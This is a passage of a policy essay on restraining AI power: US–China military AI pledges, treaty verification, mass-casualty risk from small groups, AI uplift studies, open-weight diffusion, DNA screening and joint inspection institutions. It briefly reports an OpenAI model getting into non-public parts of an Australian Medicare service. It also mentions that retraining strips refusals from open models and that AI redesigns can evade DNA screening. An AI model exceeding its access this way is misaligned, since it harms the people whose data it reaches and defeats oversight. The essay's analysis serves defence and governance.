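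But "any lawful use" lets the department decide what is lawful, at least until somebody sues. Anthropic wrote its limits into contracts that the department could read, which makes them very different from a secret loyalty. The wider ban also showed other companies what they might lose by refusing. A contract is a weak check on the government in any case, since the department can buy from a competitor. It would be better for Congress to set these limits, because a statute would bind every supplier and voters can remove the legislators who pass it.

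### The Trump–Xi pledge and the UN talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments have not explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nobody has said what counts as major or how either side would detect a breach.

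The pledge could still reduce the danger of a flash war between automated forces, but it would do nothing to prevent a coup. A president who personally ordered a million drones into the capital would satisfy it, because one human would be involved. Human enforcers restrain a ruler only when an order needs many people's cooperation.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of experts has worked on draft international rules. Even binding rules might not apply to a ruler's use of such weapons at home, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers civil wars but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

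### What a treaty partner could ask to see

A state negotiating an agreement on AI can reasonably ask its rival for evidence that no single person or small group could use the rival's AI to break the agreement, but it can't expect the rival to become a democracy first. The most useful evidence is whatever the rival can show without exposing its military secrets.

Each party should publish the laws governing who may use armed AI inside the country, who may retrain it, and which orders it must refuse. A government can easily ignore published laws, but officials and courts can cite them, and a partner would notice if the government repealed them. Each party should also let inspectors speak privately with the staff who build and run government AI, and protect anyone among them who reports a breach. Inspectors would want these interviews anyway to find hidden data centres.

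The most that partner countries could reasonably demand of each other is that two separate institutions approve every change to the models that run each country's police and armed forces. Partners would not need to see each other's models, because inspectors could compare hashes of the approved versions with hashes of the systems running on a sample of machines. Governments would resist inspections at secret bases, so the partners could start with police systems and the large data centres that inspectors already visit.

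A partner should not expect to see the tests that show when a weapon will refuse to fire. An enemy who knew them could trigger a refusal, for example by disguising its soldiers as civilians. Counting human operators would not reveal much either, because a software update could make them unnecessary overnight.

These demands would be more informative in some countries than in others. In the United States, the second institution could answer to Congress, which the president doesn't control. In China, Xi leads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands the armed forces, so two Chinese institutions might both sign on his orders. Other Chinese leaders may want a real second key for their own protection, but foreigners would struggle to tell whether they had one. There is some reason to doubt American checks too, after a year in which the government tried to cut a company off from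 all defence contractors for refusing its terms. If a partner can't confirm that anyone can refuse the ruler, it should insist on tighter limits on chips and training, which restrict what the ruler can do regardless of intent.

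## Binding small groups and individuals

Limits on chips and training bind governments and the companies they license, but not a cult, a criminal gang or a biology student with a grudge. Such people aren't party to any agreement and can download an open-weight model. They also usually have no territory or exports for a foreign government to threaten. A state can promise to stop them, but its ability to keep that promise depends on its own police, laboratories and companies.

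### Omniviolence

Deudney calls mass violence that has escaped the control of states "omniviolence". He used the term in the title of a 2010 chapter, *Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government*. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, lists cults, revolutionary movements, coup plotters and gangs among those who might want nuclear weapons.

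Others have since extended the word beyond nuclear weapons. Phil Torres's Nautilus essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) applies it to biology, drones and cyberattack, and measures it by the ratio of killers to killed. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, or about 157 deaths per attacker. In a scenario Torres takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people program a swarm of tiny armed drones that kills a million, or about 330,000 deaths per attacker. Killing that many people used to require an army, whose members could refuse to take part.

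The ratio describes what a competent attacker might do, and many attackers have been incompetent. Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, discussed the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in his 1997 article *The Next Lenin* in The National Interest. Experts thought the cult had the technical means to kill tens of thousands of people, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed twelve. Iklé thought the toll was low because people who want destruction for its own sake tend to plan badly. He was more afraid of a disciplined revolutionary who would use such weapons to bring down a government from inside the country, where nuclear retaliation is useless.

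Some non-state groups can be deterred. *Liberty and Armageddon*, a chapter of Michael Ignatieff's *The Lesser Evil* (2004), points out that militants who fight for a particular people have to consider what reprisals would do to that people. Neither a loner nor a cult that expects the world to end has this concern. Governments should therefore worry most about AI helping people who have no constituency.

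### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Glass and batteries are too common for anyone to confiscate in time. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost. In reality the material for a bomb is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that beforehand.

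Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its gravest collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

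A weapon could be harder to make than Szilard's and still meet that threshold. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to make one. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but if it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom turns to policing after rejecting two alternatives: stopping all invention, which would itself be a catastrophe, and changing people's motives, which would achieve little. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so nobody knows how few attackers could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept almost every plot. Such policing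 would also require global governance, because a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to police its people.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedy would be worth its dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Under the hypothesis, continued invention will eventually produce such a weapon, but that could happen next year or in three centuries, so a government can't use the hypothesis alone to decide how much liberty to give up now.

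### More actors, worse odds

If each of n actors has an independent yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 0.1 per cent.

| Actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

For 1,000 actors to pose the same yearly risk as two, each would have to be about 500 times less likely to act.

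Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this formula to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology might last. To roughly count the people who could exploit a dangerous genetic technique, he searched a medical database and found about 180,000 authors with at least five papers on genetic methods in eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, it would have at least an even chance of lasting a century only if each one's yearly chance of ending it was no more than about one in 26 million. His count is far too high for the present because, as he notes, an actor must be able to make and deliver the weapon as well as understand it.

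The formula assumes that the actors are independent, but they read the same papers and use the same models, so a new weapon may work for many of them or for none. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a weapon works, and that if it does, each of 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of using it each year. Each person's average chance of attacking in the next year is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one attack is 10 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if they were independent. If several years then pass without an attack, people have some reason to think that the weapon doesn't work. But imitators would learn from a first success, and several attacks might follow quickly.

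The chance also differs between actors. Most people would never attempt mass murder, while a few would attempt it as soon as they could. If one person in a million is like that, the chance that at least one person with access to a weapon will want to use it is 0.1 per cent when 1,000 randomly chosen people have access, and 63 per cent when a million do. Each actor's chance also changes as attackers learn and defences improve. The table's figures are therefore not a forecast, but the risk does grow with the number of people who have access, and it grows slowly at first if access is limited to vetted people.

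### How much does AI help a novice?

In biology, how much AI helps a novice depends on whether the novice is writing or working in a laboratory. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and people who also had the model averaged 63 per cent. In a study that Scale AI and SecureBio published in early 2026, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

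The results in a real laboratory were very different. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless versions of tasks that someone would need to master to build a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty ran from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely.

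The gap probably exists because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. The bench trial is better evidence about weapons than the written tests, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as a plan. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Its participants were also novices, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, and such a person may be more dangerous.

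Cyberattacks require no laboratory skills, and AI already helps unskilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in early 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually moved on from well-defended networks. A single case can't show how much the same person would have managed without AI, but it does suggest that ordinary precautions still stop many of the people AI has newly equipped to attack.

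### How fast capability spreads

A dangerous ability usually appears first in the models of a few rich companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why it then spreads. Chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing, so each dollar spent on training buys a better model every year. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and the biggest spenders can reach a level nobody has reached before (the "performance effect").

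Together, the two effects mean that the leaders usually encounter a new danger before everyone else does. Training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the price of computing halves every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12 million in one year and about $160,000 in three.

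The leaders can use their head start to prepare defences, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. But a head start is worth less in fields where attack is much easier than defence, or where performance reaches a ceiling and followers can catch up completely. Some dangerous models may also take too little computing to require a large company. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use about a hundred times as much computing in a single training run without reporting it.

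Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities widely available much sooner than falling training costs would, because the public gets the results of a training run that somebody else paid for. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is longer for cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the UK AI Security Institute found a range of four to seven months, as Semafor reports in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

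These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Even ten months is very little time to develop a vaccine and manufacture it for everyone.

Most people can't run the largest open models at home, since these need several expensive chips, but they can rent the chips by the hour. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. Once someone has a model on their own card, its developer can't monitor what they ask it or withdraw the model.

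### What states can promise one another

States can't sign a treaty on behalf of every individual, but they can accept a duty to police their own territory. They already have such a duty for weapons of mass destruction under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It requires every state to pass laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their export. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that haven't joined the separate weapons treaties.

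By the Council's 2022 review, 185 of the 193 members had submitted at least one report on their laws. These reports show only what governments say they have enacted, and the committee that receives them has no power to inspect laboratories or punish anyone. Many poorer states lack the staff to enforce such laws. The committee can match them with donors but has no large budget of its own.

Resolution 1540 doesn't mention AI, but it covers technology on national control lists, so governments could extend it to some models by listing their weights. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most capable closed models to its export controls while exempting open-weight ones. It dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

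Synthetic DNA is a better place to start, because someone building a pathogen from scratch would probably have to buy it. A consortium of the larger suppliers has screened orders and customers voluntarily since 2009. In 2023, researchers at MIT placed test orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. AI can also redesign a harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognises it. A team led by Microsoft found this weakness, helped suppliers fix it, and reported in 2025 that the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

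States could make screening compulsory, test suppliers with decoy orders, and have suppliers share suspicious requests so that a refused customer can't go to another supplier. Laboratories could avoid these checks if they had machines to make their own DNA. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA as a service instead. That would slow some legitimate research, but far fewer people would be monitored than under general surveillance.

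Rules for releasing weights are harder to agree on. Anyone can remove an open model's refusals by retraining it, so testing the model as released proves little. Developers should test what it can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. When researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this for biology, the model still lacked the knowledge after extensive retraining meant to restore it, but it could use the missing facts if a user supplied them.

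Parties could agree not to publish a model that fails such a test until defences are ready. The rule would have to include China, because Z.ai and other Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and an American ban would only send users to them. The rule would also have a drawback in republican terms, because open weights let outsiders study a model and let small countries and firms use AI without permission from Washington, Beijing or a handful of companies. Keeping every strong model closed would give those governments and companies more power. The rule should therefore apply to particular dangerous abilities, chiefly in biology, and lapse once good defences exist. It could not last much longer anyway, since at the rates above, a model too expensive for almost anyone to train today would be within a small group's budget in three or four years.

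### The weakest link

An attacker who can travel or work online will choose the country with the worst policing. Suppose 190 states would stop 99 per cent of plots on their territory and three would stop 10 per cent. If plotters know this and can reach any of the three, the world will stop only 10 per cent of plots, and better policing in the other 190 would make no difference. If each of 193 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of policing well enough, the chance that all would do so would be only 14 per cent.

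Ignatieff counted 10 to 15 states that were too weak, poor or divided to deny terrorists a refuge. Threats are useless against a government that wants to comply but can't. Richer states would do better to pay for its laboratory security and train its investigators, since this would protect them too. But if a government could comply and refuses, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses out of respect for its citizens' privacy. If accepted, this comparison could justify intervening against a country because it protects its citizens' freedom.

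Catching every plotter would require almost every state to cooperate, because plotters could be anywhere, but controlling a scarce product requires only the states that make it. A few countries host most of the large DNA suppliers, and fewer still make advanced chips. These countries could refuse to supply buyers in places without adequate rules, which would protect everyone without requiring local policing everywhere. This would give the exporters a good deal of power over poorer countries, so they should have to give reasons for a refusal and let the buyer appeal.

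### Watching people, controlling materials or strengthening defences

The "High-tech Panopticon" is the most complete protection Bostrom describes, and the most disturbing. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

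Even a very accurate system for detecting people who are planning mass murder would flag many innocent people. If one person in a million is planning mass murder, there are about 8,000 plotters in the world. Suppose the system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It will then flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. If the police imprisoned everyone this system flagged, they would imprison about ten times that many.

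Repression is a more serious problem than error. A government able to intercept any plot could also stop any strike, protest or opposition campaign while people were still discussing it. If AI had also replaced its soldiers and police, its people would be unable to organise against it and would have nobody inside it to appeal to. Bostrom recognises that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. In Deudney's terms, the state would have ended anarchy among individuals by creating an unchecked hierarchy.

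Deudney already sees a milder form of this in measures against nuclear terrorism, which he writes have a "liberty fallout" that erodes individual rights. Attackers may even count on that erosion. Iklé's revolutionary would use his weapons to make a democracy abandon its rights one at a time, until it had destroyed its own legitimacy. Ignatieff similarly describes a country defeated by terrorism as one with sealed borders, constant identity checks and detention camps, whose people have survived but are no longer free.

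However, a government that does nothing may reach the same outcome. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas warning of a new weapon could come only hours or days ahead. He suggests building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. This would save time in an emergency, but whoever wins the next election or carries out the next coup would inherit a finished instrument of control. It would be better to prepare narrow emergency powers, such as the power to halt DNA shipments for a week or to trace everyone who has ordered a particular sequence.

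Deudney's own proposals for nuclear weapons include some policing. He would apply criminal law to individuals everywhere, including heads of state, with common police standards and courts open to all. But his plan centres on fissile material. The world's fissile uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that detectors can pick up. If states account for this material, they need to know much less about what people say and think.

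Supply controls are the best republican answer to small groups, and they work wherever an attack needs something scarce. Synthetic DNA is scarce enough for now that inspectors can check a few hundred suppliers, and people outside the trade hardly notice. These controls will miss an attacker who already works in a well-equipped laboratory, so laboratories also need background checks and a rule that nobody handles the most dangerous agents alone. Supply controls do almost nothing against cyberattacks, which need only a computer and an AI model.

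The remaining protection has to come from defence, which works even when nobody knows who the attacker is. A patched program resists both a teenager and an intelligence service. In April 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and first gave it to companies that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models spread. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so defenders have roughly that long to make repairs.

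Biological defence is slower but follows a simple rule. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections. For a disease with an R of 3, that is two thirds. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and fast tests could provide much of this protection against a new pathogen before a vaccine is ready. Rival states could share the equipment without giving away military secrets, and none of it would help a government find its critics. These defences are hard to fund in years without an outbreak. They also can't save the first victims, and a sufficiently contagious disease with a long period before symptoms might spread despite them.

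Neither material controls nor defence would be enough against a true "easy nuke", a weapon made from common goods that no precaution could stop. If one existed, even a republican would have to consider much heavier surveillance, and would want to split control of it among bodies able to stop one another. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI has created such a weapon. Governments could watch for it by repeating the 2025 bench trial with each new generation of models, including open-weight ones with their refusals removed. If novices began to succeed, officials would know that laboratory skill was no longer a barrier and that they had to rely more on DNA screening and public health.

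## Building joint institutions without creating a new sovereign

Chip counts, training caps and rules for DNA suppliers all need inspectors. Inspectors who work only for the state they inspect will tend to find what it wants them to find. But if they work for a joint agency strong enough to close an American or a Chinese data centre, that agency has power over both countries. It would know where the large computing sites were, how to shut them down and how the leading developers trained their models. Anyone who captured the agency could use that knowledge against its member states.

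Calhoun's distinction between acting and preventing action suggests a way to limit the danger. The agency could have the power to inspect AI projects and stop them, but no frontier models, large computing sites or armed force of its own. It could still do harm by stopping one side's projects and not the other's, so its members need some way to stop the agency.

### Why the 1946 plans failed

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its technical advisers worked under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of their ideas. The advisers rejected the obvious plan, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, because as long as states ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what each state intended to do with them. They also doubted that good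 scientists would spend their careers inspecting others, and thought inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants and license states to do the safe work. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would still have comparable ones on theirs. This dispersal was a republican safeguard because it protected members from each other and gave them some protection if the authority itself went wrong.

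President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought its enforcement was too weak, so he added guaranteed punishment for violators that no country could veto. Acheson considered this a mistake. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a major war, and no voting rule could determine whether other countries would fight one. The change added little security and gave Moscow a good reason to reject the plan.

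The Soviet Union had other reasons to object to the American plan. Most UN members were friendly to the United States, so an authority that decided by majority vote would have looked American-controlled. The United States would also have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory to surveys, and in July, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini. The Soviet counterproposal was biased the other way, requiring the destruction of the American bombs within three months and offering hardly any inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

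Stalin might well have refused any plan that let in foreigners before he had a bomb, so the failure doesn't prove that a better design would have succeeded. But the advisers' central idea, that a rule works best when the forbidden thing is easy to recognise, is still useful for AI, because a large undeclared data centre would be easy to recognise. International ownership is much harder to copy, because there was no civil nuclear industry to take over in 1946, whereas an AI authority would have to take over companies that people in many countries already depend on.

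In the plan, the advisers also hoped to make some nuclear material safe to license by "denaturing" it, or mixing in other isotopes to spoil it for bombs. Within weeks, government scientists had to explain that this would not always be enough. An authority that licensed AI models because they refused dangerous requests would take a similar risk, since retraining can remove the refusals.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

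In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule. Both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly worked on enriching uranium. They began to open up in 1983, when Argentina revealed its enrichment plant. In 1987 Brazil announced that it had enriched uranium. Each government told the other shortly before it told the public. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear weapons and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

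ABACC has a commission of four, two from each country. Its secretary and deputy secretary come from different countries and take turns in the senior post. It has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear bodies. These inspectors know the technology, and they have a reason to be thorough because each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

Two countries that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting the same sites and drawing its own conclusions, under an agreement that came into force in 1994. ABACC can't punish anyone. If one country seriously breaks their bilateral agreement, the penalty is that the other may inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States and suspend or end the agreement, which would leave that other country free to arm.

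The arrangement has limits. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect the design. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a partly obstructed view and relied on checking the uranium going in and out. Neither country has adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to places a state hasn't declared. ABACC is therefore better at checking declared material than at finding hidden plants, and an AI inspectorate would have the same weakness.

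Argentina and Brazil also had an easier task than the United States and China would. Neither had a bomb, their programmes were of similar size, and they had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. A joint AI institution would have to manage a large gap in compute, private companies that own most of the technology, and third countries with good reason to fear a deal made without them. Those countries would need to take on the IAEA's role.

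### Seven choices

Each choice below can push an institution towards anarchy or towards hierarchy.

| Choice | Towards anarchy | Towards hierarchy | Republican middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | States stay out at no cost | Founders bind everyone, willing or not | The two leading powers and the main chip-making countries start; others gain chips and a vote by joining |
| Voting | Every member has a veto | A simple majority or the director decides | Loosening a limit needs both powers and a majority of the rest |
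| Inspection | By invitation | Permanent staff enter anywhere | Rivals inspect each other, with third-country witnesses |
| Halting a project | Only its owner | The agency, indefinitely | Either power for a short time; longer with an independent panel |
| Response to violations | Each state judges and retaliates | The agency punishes | The agency finds the facts; states apply measures agreed beforehand |
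| Amendment | Everyone must ratify every change | The agency rewrites the rules | Members can tighten limits quickly, but new powers need ratification |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Forbidden | Long notice, with inspections continuing |

A small group of founding members is quicker to assemble, but the founders will be tempted to write rules that suit themselves. Requiring a majority of the other members to approve any exemption would give those members a check on the founders and a reason to join.

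Giving every member a veto would paralyse the body. Under the first American constitution, an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked an import duty that the union needed to pay its debts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, provided that they include a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. The change then binds every party without further ratification, but adding a new chemical requires ratification. An AI agreement could likewise let members tighten existing limits by vote but require ratification to grant the agency new powers. Any loosening could require the consent of both the United States and China.

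The Chemical Weapons Convention usefully lets surprise inspections go ahead by default. Any party can demand one of another, and the governing council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The host can cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. In the convention's first quarter-century, however, no state made such a demand, probably because it would have been a serious accusation, and embarrassing if inspectors found nothing. Routine random visits avoid this problem because no state has to accuse another.

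The power to halt a project is the hardest to assign. Suppose the US government always votes to let suspicious training runs in the United States continue. Suppose also that China and an independent panel each recognise 80 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly condemn 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If either can halt a run alone, they will stop 96 per cent of dangerous runs but also 19 per cent of harmless ones. If both must agree, they will stop only 64 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones.

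The parties could combine the two rules. Either China or the panel could halt an American run for two weeks, and extending the halt would need both. Most dangerous runs would then stop at once, and few harmless ones would lose more than two weeks. The panel would need to use those weeks to gather new evidence, because without it about a third of the dangerous runs would start again. If close inspection raised the accuracy of both China and the panel to 95 per cent, they would keep about 90 per cent of the dangerous runs stopped. China might also halt every American run out of spite, so a government whose complaint proved baseless should lose the right to call another halt for some months. The United States would have the same power over Chinese runs.

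Separate bodies should find violations and punish them, because an agency that does both has an incentive to find violations. Members could agree in advance to respond to a violation by inspecting more closely, then by stopping chip deliveries, and finally by releasing the other parties from the limit that the violator had broken. Nobody could force a great power to comply, as Acheson saw, but if it broke a limit, it would lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint.

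Withdrawal should require more notice than the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The period should at least exceed the time a departing state would need to get dangerously far ahead. Inspections should continue until the notice period ends, and the remaining parties should be free to prepare.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

China announced an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit in May 2026 but gave no date. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued such talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little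 as possible.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House says both leaders chose the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". Wu (2026) adds in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

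Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had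 also not announced a separate date for the November session.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November filled in none of these details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. Apart from the pledge about humans and military AI, the meeting produced little more than a shared interest in the subject. AsiaOne reports that three days before the meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

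The two governments have agreed to communicate, but they have set no limits on AI and allowed no inspections, and neither can stop anything the other does. A system of restraint has to answer seven questions, and the channel helps with only a small part of one, verification, and only if each side chooses to report honestly.

A working channel between the American and Chinese governments could still prevent a war. If one country's AI system interfered with the other's nuclear command network, that government could have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). American and Chinese experts have suggested a hotline for such cases, a ban on touching nuclear systems, and a rule that humans must control major cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China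 minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

A government that launched an attack could also use the hotline to claim the attack was an accident. An alert is easier to believe if the sender identifies the systems responsible, shuts them down and hands over records that the victim can compare with its own. The sender also has to learn of the incident in time to send an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare data service. Australia's government didn't learn of this until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Since the White House Accord creates no legal duties, Washington would need a law requiring companies to report such incidents within hours.

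### From notification to shared control

The governments of Argentina and Brazil first shared information, then exchanged visits, and finally inspected each other. The United States and China could follow a similar path.

| Stage | What the parties do | Sign that it works | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report defined incidents and large training runs over a line staffed day and night | A government reports something embarrassing before its rival discovers it | Nobody answers, or one side suspends the line over an unrelated quarrel |
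| Inspection | Visit equal numbers of each other's sites, with third-country witnesses | Inspectors find discrepancies and the host corrects them | The host delays visits, or the reports are always perfect |
| Shared control | Use joint keys and temporary halts for the largest runs | Each power has obeyed a halt it disliked | Exemptions multiply, or a party builds large clusters outside the system |

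*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the usual model for notification, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centres became useful because arms treaties specified what each side had to send. Under New START alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Officials who exchange routine messages every day are more likely to recognise an unusual one. This fits the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the United States and China need a habit of talking. Their AI channel has no list yet of what each side must send, and writing one should be the next step.

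A sign of failure at this stage would be one side refusing to talk because of a dispute, as China has done before. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and in 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Placing the AI dialogue inside trade negotiations exposes it to similar interruptions, so the two sides should keep the incident line separate from all other negotiations.

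Inspection could begin with one data centre on each side, chosen by the host, and later move to sites picked at random from a declared list. Large computing sites always have broken chips, late paperwork and jobs that overrun, so the parties should worry if reports never mention such problems. The inspectors are probably not looking hard or not reporting what they see. Shared control should follow only when inspectors can tell a large training run from other work, because it is dangerous to give the power to halt runs to people who have to guess.

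### Can institutions move fast enough?

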